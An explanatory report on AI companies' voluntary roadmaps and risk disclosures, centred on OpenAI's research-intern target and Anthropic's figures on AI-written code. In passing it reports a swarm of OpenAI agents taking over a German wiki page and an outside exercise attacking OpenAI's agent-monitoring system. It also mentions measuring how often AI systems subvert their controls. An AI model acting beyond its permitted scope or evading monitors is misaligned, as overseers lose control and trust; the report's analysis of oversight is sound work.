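# Voluntary roadmaps and risk disclosures by AI companies, and whether they improve outside scrutiny

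## What AI companies publish about their plans and risks, and how to test whether it helps

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They publish documents about what they expect their systems to do, how dangerous those systems might be, and what they intend to do about the danger. Most of these disclosures are voluntary. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions had by then begun to require such practices by law.

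Outsiders depend on these documents because they can see little for themselves. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but the company that built it often starts using it internally well before release, which is known as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer could understate the risks of such a model if no outside party can check.

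### The documents

Eight kinds of document come up repeatedly.

- A capability roadmap gives outsiders a rough idea of what is coming and how long they have to prepare. The Information picked out an example from an OpenAI livestream in autumn 2025: AI that can do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028.
- Internal research figures measure how much of a company's own work AI does. They are direct evidence about a process outsiders cannot watch, in units the company picked.
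- A safety framework is a company's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. From it an outsider learns which dangers the company says it will test for and what it says it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026.
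- A safety roadmap lists goals for safety work, usually with dates, so that an outsider can see which protections do not exist yet. Anthropic publishes one covering security, misuse, the behaviour of the models themselves, and policy.
- A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. It gives an outsider reasoning to attack as well as a conclusion. Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance.
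- A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, capabilities and safeguards. It is a snapshot of one product, and may leave out internal uses of AI that have nothing to do with that product.
- A public warning shows what a company's leaders say they fear. In June 2026, Scientific American reported, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, or halt it for a while.
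- A share prospectus is the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Securities law penalises misleading statements and omissions in it, so an outsider can see which risks the company thought it unwise to leave out.

### Recursive self-improvement and research acceleration

Much of this material concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, which carried the warning above, says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

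Partial automation of AI research is a step towards full automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over part of one stage or, eventually, all four. The worry is that this could create a feedback loop, in which a model finds improvements to AI software, the improvements yield a more capable model, and that model finds more. Many copies could work at once, day and night, as long as there are chips to run them. A shortage of chips might slow the loop, since experiments need them too.

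If the loop took hold, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, and the people nominally in charge might no longer understand the work. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They do not assume the gap will widen, because AI systems leave extensive logs, which can be easier to audit than a human researcher's work, and AI tools can help with the checking.

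AI research acceleration is how many times faster a company's AI progress is because AI does part of the work. A value of two means that one year brings progress that would otherwise have taken two. This can differ greatly from how much faster the staff work. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments and interpreting the results takes the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would only double the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the same point about its own figures, noting that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of the effort and become the bottleneck.

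Self-reported gains in speed can also exceed gains in the value of the work. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure.

Experts also disagree about how to convert a productivity gain into a gain in overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it had observed. The essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. If productivity means how fast each person works, Anthropic's estimate implies that people would have to work about forty times as fast to double progress, while the essay's guess is five times. A company may set an early warning threshold, which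 is a level of acceleration chosen in advance that should trigger closer attention. Whether a given productivity figure means the company has crossed that threshold depends on which conversion is right.

### Voluntary disclosure and enforceable reporting

Voluntary disclosure is information that a company chooses to publish and can change or stop publishing without legal penalty. Enforceable reporting is information that a company must give the public or a regulator, and it can be penalized for leaving information out or giving false information. The two differ in five ways.

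| | Voluntary disclosure | Enforceable reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content | The company | The law sets a minimum, in more or less detail |
| Who sees it | Anyone, minus what the company redacts | The public or only a regulator, depending on the law |
| Who checks it | Nobody, unless the company lets a reviewer in | A regulator, if it has the powers and the staff |
| What happens if it is false | Loss of reputation; general laws against fraud and deception may apply | A specific penalty, if someone detects and proves the falsehood |
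| Whether the company can withdraw it | Yes, at any time | Not while the duty lasts |

Enforceable reporting is not better than voluntary disclosure in every respect. New state laws in California and New York require companies to report some information to officials in confidence, so the public may learn more from a company's blog. Penalties also do little if nobody checks for violations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies rules on disclosing training data and describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the mechanisms that would ensure the disclosures are accurate. It finds the same weakness in American nutrition labels, which people often cite as the model for AI transparency.

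Anthropic states on its safety roadmap that the goals are "subject to change", although it also says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it could not deliver. The public version is redacted, while the full text goes to staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

### Who can use what the companies publish

Evaluators can do the most with a company's claims, provided the company gives them access to its systems. In October 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that they could not have found just by reading what OpenAI publishes.

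Forecasters work from the published numbers alone. They can use a figure on automation to estimate when some capability will arrive, but any error in the figure carries over into the estimate. Journalists can look for what a company left out. For example, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it had met a research target, along with evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

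Investors can refuse to buy shares, sell the ones they hold, or sue over a misleading prospectus. They care about danger to the company, which only partly overlaps with danger to everyone else. Regulators can demand documents and impose fines where a statute lets them. Legislators can write such statutes and hold hearings beforehand. In September 2026, for example, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents.

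*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared to guide the state's lawmakers, favours public disclosure over reports to government alone in many cases. It argues that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harm from a technology. These groups usually cannot compel companies to act, so their findings have to reach someone who can.

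### Four questions for every case

Whether a given document helps any of these people depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Is the statement specific enough to be wrong?
2. Did anyone outside check it with adequate evidence?
3. Can it be compared across companies and over time?
4. Did it arrive while someone could still act?

A company's statement can be proven wrong only if it includes a date or a threshold and uses terms that the company cannot redefine later. Words such as "improve", "substantial" and "soon" are consistent with almost any outcome.

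Outside reviews can check a company's claims to different degrees. In its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR assesses separately whether the company presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the reviewer agrees with the claim. This helps because a reviewer may believe a conclusion for reasons the company never gave. How freely the reviewer can work also matters. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and none had the right to approve the final report. But each could redact non-public information about itself, and could have dropped out without METR telling anyone. METR also wrote, with unusual candour, that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its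 judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. So even one of the deepest outside checks so far was not designed to hold a company to account.

Comparing companies' disclosures requires a common measure. OpenAI has reported hours of agent work per hour of human work, while Anthropic has reported the share of its code that its model Claude wrote, and the two figures can't be converted into each other. Chan and colleagues propose standard metrics, including how researchers divide their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. They recommend considering several metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

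How early a disclosure needs to come depends on the reader. An investor needs the facts before buying, while a legislature needs them perhaps a year before the event. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report on internal deployment every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changes significantly.

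To see how the questions work, suppose a company called Larkfield announces, "We expect AI to carry out a substantial share of our research within a couple of years." Now suppose it had instead written: "By 30 June 2027 our best model will complete at least 60% of a fixed set of 200 research tasks, each of which takes our staff one to three days, with no human help after the first instruction. An outside evaluator wrote 50 of the tasks, keeps them secret and marks all 200. We will publish the score every quarter."

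In June, the model completes 92 of the 150 tasks that Larkfield could see (61%) and 22 of the 50 secret ones (44%). The total is 114 out of 200, or 57%, so Larkfield has missed its target. Under the vague wording, it could have announced success or said nothing, and nobody could have contradicted it. The outside check also changed the result, since Larkfield would have passed on the visible tasks alone. The gap between the two scores suggests that it had tuned its model to the visible tasks.

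Quarterly scores on a fixed test show a company's trend, but they can't be compared with a rival's score on a different test. A regulator who saw a score of 49% in March would have known that the threshold was near with three months left to respond, whereas no one would have learned anything from the vague version at any point.

The precise version still has a weakness that answering the questions would not reveal. If the 200 tasks leave out choosing what to research, a model could pass the test while research as a whole barely sped up. A company that expects outsiders to grade its work also has a reason to choose an easy test.

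### The dispute over voluntary disclosure

OpenAI defends its disclosures by arguing that the public cannot have an informed debate about systems it knows nothing about. It also argues that publishing early figures, along with the methods behind them, encourages other companies to do the same and helps the field move towards shared standards. Charnock and colleagues add that anyone can check later claims against a published statement, and that a company may want to catch up if a rival is visibly doing better. Anthropic gives an internal reason for publishing dated goals, which is that they act as a "forcing function" that gets separate departments to coordinate.

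Critics object that companies can choose which results to publish. A company that tracks ten measures can publish only the three that flatter it, and readers cannot tell whether the other seven contain bad news. Critics also see a marketing motive, since a warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the June warning came as Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that the warning was bluster, and recalled that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had called one of its models too powerful to release publicly. The timing is awkward, but it is weak evidence about motive because a company can profit from a warning it believes.

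The most serious criticism of voluntary disclosure is that it replaces regulation. Scholars use the term "transparency washing" for cases where a company publishes a great deal and the appearance of openness reduces the pressure on everyone to change anything. Voluntary promises are also a poor substitute for rules because the company can rewrite them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 revision of its framework broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

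Whether voluntary disclosure helps depends largely on what would exist if the companies published nothing. OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. That is hard to square with the idea that it publishes to avoid regulation, though calling for a rule commits it to little until someone drafts one. In California, voluntary practice came first and the legislature built on it. In the findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, which the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, the legislature stated that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. It added that not all developers were providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient", and that reporting therefore had to become mandatory. A critic can reply that this let the companies write the model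 for the law. Charnock and colleagues note that the law requires developers to assess the risks of internal deployment and submit summaries every quarter, but does not specify what information about those deployments they should disclose.

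## OpenAI's dated targets for automating AI research

OpenAI's roadmap is a useful first case because one of its two deadlines has passed and the company has published its own assessment of the result. On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, held a livestream about the company's new corporate structure and its plans. In the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Altman promised "an unusual level of transparency" about research goals because he thinks it is in the public interest. Pachocki then gave target dates of September 2026 for AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" and March 2028 for a "fully automated AI researcher".

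Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". On X, Altman described the first target as an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and the second as a "true automated AI researcher".

Later in the livestream Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres and chips, and would need much more if the work Pachocki had described succeeded. So besides informing the public, the roadmap gave investors and suppliers a reason to think such spending might make sense. The targets were probably still sincere. Pachocki presented them as the dates OpenAI used for its own planning, and a company that has committed that much money to a plan probably believes in it.

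### How the wording changed

When they announced the first target, neither man said what would count as an intern. Pachocki had just suggested a general way to measure models, by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can do. He estimated about five hours for the models of the day, based on contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. But he did not say how long the tasks would have to be for a model to count as an intern, or how often it would have to succeed at them.

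The descriptions kept changing over the following months. Arnett (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the 2028 goal as a system of many agents that could tackle problems too large for humans. In April 2026 a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know the intern had arrived. He answered, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work mostly alone and how specific its instructions must be. An intern could carry out a particular idea for improving a model. This answer, which included no number, appears to be the closest OpenAI came to publicly defining the intern before the deadline.

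In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) restated the 2028 goal in a company plan, *Built for broad benefit*, writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research together with its staff. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the first target met and defined "research intern" in the same paragraph.

| When and where | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due March 2028 |
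|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Pachocki on the livestream | "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" | "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", and a system that delivers larger projects autonomously |
| October 2025, Altman on the livestream | "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" | "like a legitimate AI researcher" |
| October 2025, Altman on X | An "automated AI research intern" on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | "a true automated AI researcher" |
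| June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | Not mentioned | "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside staff |
| September 2026, OpenAI | A system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | "an automated AI researcher" that can work under human supervision |

Pachocki's 2025 wording said the intern would help OpenAI's researchers get more done, while the September 2026 definition describes what the system can do. A system could meet the later definition without speeding anyone up, for instance if checking its work took as long as doing the work by hand. The later definition also omits the earlier reference to hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

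Calling this a plain lowering of the bar would be unfair, though. "A few days" is more demanding than the five hours Pachocki had mentioned, and more specific than anything he or Altman had said about the intern. Pachocki had also told the podcast in April that the intern would need specific instructions, so OpenAI did not invent the "well-defined" qualifier after seeing its results. The bigger problem is that OpenAI released the definition together with the verdict, so nobody outside the company could have said in August whether it was about to hit or miss its target.

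The 2028 target changed more. If AI did a third of OpenAI's research in March 2028, the company would arguably have met the June version but clearly missed the October one. Altman and Pachocki still listed "an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals in June, so the change may reflect less confidence rather than a new target. They also wrote that automating everything entirely would be dangerous, which is a reasonable argument for keeping people involved. But OpenAI did not point out the change in either document, so anyone preparing for 2028 has to guess which version the company is working towards.

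### The September figures

Most of the evidence OpenAI published with its announcement was about how much its staff used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence. At the start of 2026 the median researcher used them modestly, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

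The company also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures only how long the agents ran, and that it is easy to misread as research going three times as fast. The 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours, so one agent running day and night for each researcher at work would account for nearly all of that time.

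Other figures measured research activity more directly. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents. Staff were also posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. This evidence is limited, but running agents for longer would not easily produce it, so it is more persuasive than the spending figures. OpenAI also sorted agent use into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning remained a minimal share of that use.

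Only one of the measures was directly relevant to whether agents could do an intern's work. For that measure, OpenAI took a random 2% sample of conversations from January to July, according to a discussion between OpenAI staff and readers on the forum LessWrong. An AI classifier looked for evidence that the agent had succeeded at each task, and the company grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but over the last six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

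OpenAI's classifier could mistake a confident report of success for actual success, and nobody outside the company graded the same conversations. OpenAI also excluded tasks the classifier labeled uncertain. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because it is harder to tell whether an agent has succeeded at open-ended research than whether it has fixed a bug. OpenAI described its measurements as preliminary and acknowledged that such measures are complex to develop and validate.

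### The November update

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second set of figures under the title *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This time it estimated how often agents finished tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

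| Measure | Published in September | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| The same at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | People intervened in over half of the successes | Agents completed 35% unaided |

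The value of the median researcher's agent use quadrupled in about two months. OpenAI cautioned that several things can raise this figure, including a switch to more expensive models. If staff move to a model that costs twice as much to run, the figure doubles even if they use it for the same tasks.

The averages also combine very different success rates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which jobs they give agents, which could raise the average even if the agents hadn't improved. At these rates, if staff gave agents 30 monitoring jobs and 70 coding jobs one month, then 60 and 40 in a later month, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57%.

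A change in the mix of tasks probably does not explain the whole increase, because the rate at least doubled in both groups. Outside tests are consistent with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found fast improvement. They also found that those abilities are getting harder to measure, which could make OpenAI's next milestone harder to check.

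OpenAI also surveyed its researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent, out of 101, would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That is a strong preference, but the choice was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these complaints. The researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, came from people, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

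The November update was harder to compare with the September post than it should have been, because OpenAI used a new method. It recalculated the March figures with that method, so the trend within the November post is consistent, but outsiders can't safely combine figures from the two posts. For example, if people intervened in more than half of successes, the total success rate should be more than twice the unaided rate, but this inference requires both posts to define tasks, successes and interventions in the same way.

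### Whether the figures establish the milestone

OpenAI's claim is probably true under its own definition. In October, its agents finished more than a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so with a researcher directing them they could very likely complete some well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But the claim could hardly have been false. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in twenty might qualify. It also sets no limit on human direction, so it includes work in which a researcher corrects the agent every hour.

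The published success rates do not establish how agents would perform on tasks of the length the definition mentions. The longest tasks whose results OpenAI described in words would take a person at most eight hours, and a few days of work is perhaps three times that. As a crude illustration, if a three-day task consisted of three one-day tasks, each with an independent 35% chance of success, an agent working alone would finish about 4% of three-day tasks. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and an agent can repair earlier mistakes, so the real figure could be much higher. But the example shows that success on such tasks may depend heavily on the "human direction" the definition includes.

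In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki estimated from competition results that the models could handle tasks of about five hours. OpenAI later estimated that in March 2026 agents finished only 13% of real four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Competition problems are clearly stated and have answers that can be checked, while a researcher's request usually depends on a large body of code and on things colleagues know but have not written down. A company that wanted to announce an early success could have chosen the competition measure.

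Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI would have had to show that agents meaningfully accelerated its researchers. The speedup is also plausible, and many of its staff believe in it, but none of the published figures isolates it, because spending, running time and experiment counts can all rise for other reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also noted that agents were clearly doing more of the daily work, while the gain in scientific output remained unclear.

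An experiment could isolate how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make a script for further training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could raise the score by delegating easier work. The pilot covered only one well-defined task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. OpenAI could still let an outside body run the same kind of trial with its own researchers and unreleased models, adding a group that works without agents.

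Without a trial, a sceptic would need a random sample of the conversations, including the uncertain ones, and permission to have people grade them without seeing the classifier's labels. Knowing which model OpenAI regards as the intern would also help. The company announced that it had reached the goal, but it did not name a system or say when that system had qualified. If it had named a model that was on sale, evaluators could have given that model a set of three-day tasks themselves.

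*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an outside test of harder work, reports that open-ended research remains challenging for the best agents. The team calls its findings tentative and plans a larger sample. The researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, so they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Their result does not contradict OpenAI's claim about the intern, which covers only well-defined tasks. It is relevant to the 2028 target, at least in its original version, because a fully automated researcher would have to choose its own questions.

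### What outsiders did with the dates

OpenAI gave generous early warning of both targets, more than ten months for the first and 29 months for the second. Journalists used it mostly to report the dates and, later, to hold the company to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* presented both targets as plans and left out the speakers' warnings that they might be wrong. The next day, The Information asked how realistic the 2028 date was.

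Before the deadline, The Information also asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about progress towards the intern. Brown said he would choose the company's newest model, GPT-5.6, over a human intern for most tasks. This is another test of the target, and a fairly weak one, because a manager might prefer the model just because it is faster and always available. His answer also suggests that people inside OpenAI had no single standard in mind.

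When OpenAI declared success, Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* printed the new definition alongside Altman's words from 2025, so readers could compare them. The sharpest criticism came from Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), which objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged its own success. The objection is correct, but critics could make it only because OpenAI had published a target date.

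Some readers inferred things from the charts that OpenAI had not stated. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that daily spending per researcher had levelled off at around $150 in early summer and then climbed steeply from late July. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the chart gave outsiders a rough date for an internal deployment, which companies seldom announce. On LessWrong, a reader asked why the numbers in two graphs did not match, and learned that one showed averages over seven months. Readers can clear up a confusing presentation by asking such questions in public, but they can't find a grading error this way when the underlying conversations are private.

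The evaluator METR studied the same subject without using OpenAI's target. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated capability trends to examine whether further development might let AI automate AI research to a dangerous degree. It had found this very unlikely without a dramatic break in the trend in its previous assessment, of GPT-5. Such an extrapolation is a sounder basis for forecasting than a company's target date, because others can examine the trend and argue about it.

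OpenAI already had a more formal measure in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which sets a "High" threshold for a category called AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, an internal advisory group reviewed test results and decided that neither had reached the threshold. The system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists four tests in this category, including one based on machine-learning competitions and one that involves reproducing research papers. OpenAI could have defined the intern by a score on such tests, or said in September whether the intern had crossed the threshold. It did neither in its announcement, so readers could not tell whether reaching the milestone called for new precautions.

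No government appears to have tied a decision to the September 2026 date. Doing so would have been difficult, because "sort of an intern-level" assistant is too vague a threshold for a regulator to write into a rule. The strongest call for action came from inside OpenAI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki published a separate essay on the dangers of faster progress on the same holiday weekend as the declaration, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

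In the declaration, OpenAI called for mandatory tracking of self-improvement and promised to keep publishing even without such a requirement. In November it repeated that AI companies should publish indicators, but gave no date for its next update, according to EconoTimes.

A duty to track progress would add little if each company could still choose its own measures. OpenAI's two posts would already satisfy it, even though OpenAI changed its method between them. A more useful rule would fix the definitions and reporting dates in advance, and would require a company that adopts a new method to keep publishing results under the old one for a while. It would also need to define "an automated AI researcher" well before March 2028.

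## Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI does

Anthropic published figures on the automation of its own research twice in 2026, on 4 June and 17 September. The first set came three months before OpenAI declared that its research intern had arrived, and the second came eleven days after. The June post, *When AI builds itself*, relied mostly on counts of code and a staff survey. In September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures, which cover how much of the research AI performs, how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes.

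### The June figures

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI.

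Anthropic sensibly warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, and that it expected the real gain in March to be somewhat lower than the survey result. The 80% figure is, if anything, an underestimate, because it covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic was less careful about the baseline for the eightfold figure, which it gave as 2021 to 2025 in the post's introduction and as 2024 further down. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so the two baselines are not equivalent.

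The post also included tests of research skill. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, but the models can be compared fairly because they all get the same task.

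Anthropic also tested models' judgement by finding 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asking several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic put the 20% figure in a footnote, although the 64% is hard to interpret without it.

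### From more code to faster research

Code counts are several steps away from the pace of research, and some of the gain can disappear at each step.

The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than its share of the work. Suppose an engineer spends the morning deciding what a program should do, has Claude write it in ten minutes, and spends the afternoon checking it. Claude has written all the code, but the engineer has done most of the work. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value.

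Some of the extra lines are also padding. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, ten open-source developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. Other lines do new work that nobody needed much. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have taken four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. If it would never have paid an engineer for four years to make those fixes, they were worth less to it than four years of work.

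Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes half of the engineer's time, an eightfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.5)), almost the same overall gain as from the tenfold speed-up in the earlier example. This assumes the other half takes as long as before, but it may take longer because somebody has to read the extra code, and Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck. If reviewing made the other half take a fifth longer, the whole job would be only about 1.5 times faster.

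The staff survey avoids the problems with counting lines, but people can badly misjudge their own speed. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers used much weaker models and had less practice with them, so Anthropic's staff may be off by much less. Still, Anthropic says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or what the question meant.

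### The dispute over the size of the gain

Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold figure, which responded to the system card for Mythos Preview, objected that nobody outside could tell what "four times" meant. The essay distinguishes four meanings:

- **Staff speed.** AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, with no AI.
- **Staff numbers.** AI is as useful as having four times as many people. This is worth much less than the same multiple of speed.
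- **Time saved on current work.** Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Some of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it cheap.
- **Share of the work.** AI does some fraction of the tasks or writes some fraction of the lines, as in Anthropic's 80% figure. This is hard to convert into any of the others.

The essay's low-confidence guess for staff speed was about 1.55 times. If the true value were four times, its author would expect AI that can fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years. Redwood Research therefore had reason to complain that Anthropic had published such a consequential number with almost no detail about the survey, for a model that outsiders could not test. The June post partly answered the complaint by explaining that the survey question was about output on projects people would have worked on anyway, and by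 referring readers to a later system card for the method.

Kwa argued in July that the code count alone implies a larger gain than Redwood's guess. In the example above, an engineer who codes eight times faster finishes 1.8 times as many projects and writes 1.8 times as much code. Even instantaneous coding would only double the amount, yet Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Kwa concludes that they must have found ways to use code in place of other work, such as running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

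The simplest version of Kwa's model is a standard one from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function. If C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and researchers originally spent half their time on each, research output is

R = C^0.5 × N^0.5

When C rises eightfold and N stays the same, R rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Working through the model gives these results:

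| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The final column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become far faster for engineers to produce so much of it, and that frees time for their other work. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, after allowing for the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code the most.

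This reasoning assumes that a new line of code is about as useful as an old one. Nate Rush, a METR colleague whom Kwa quotes, doubts this. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines as people for the same work, and about half of the code has very little value, then useful code has grown only about 2.5 times. The simple version of the model then gives a gain of about 1.6, almost exactly Redwood's guess. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much of the new code is useful.

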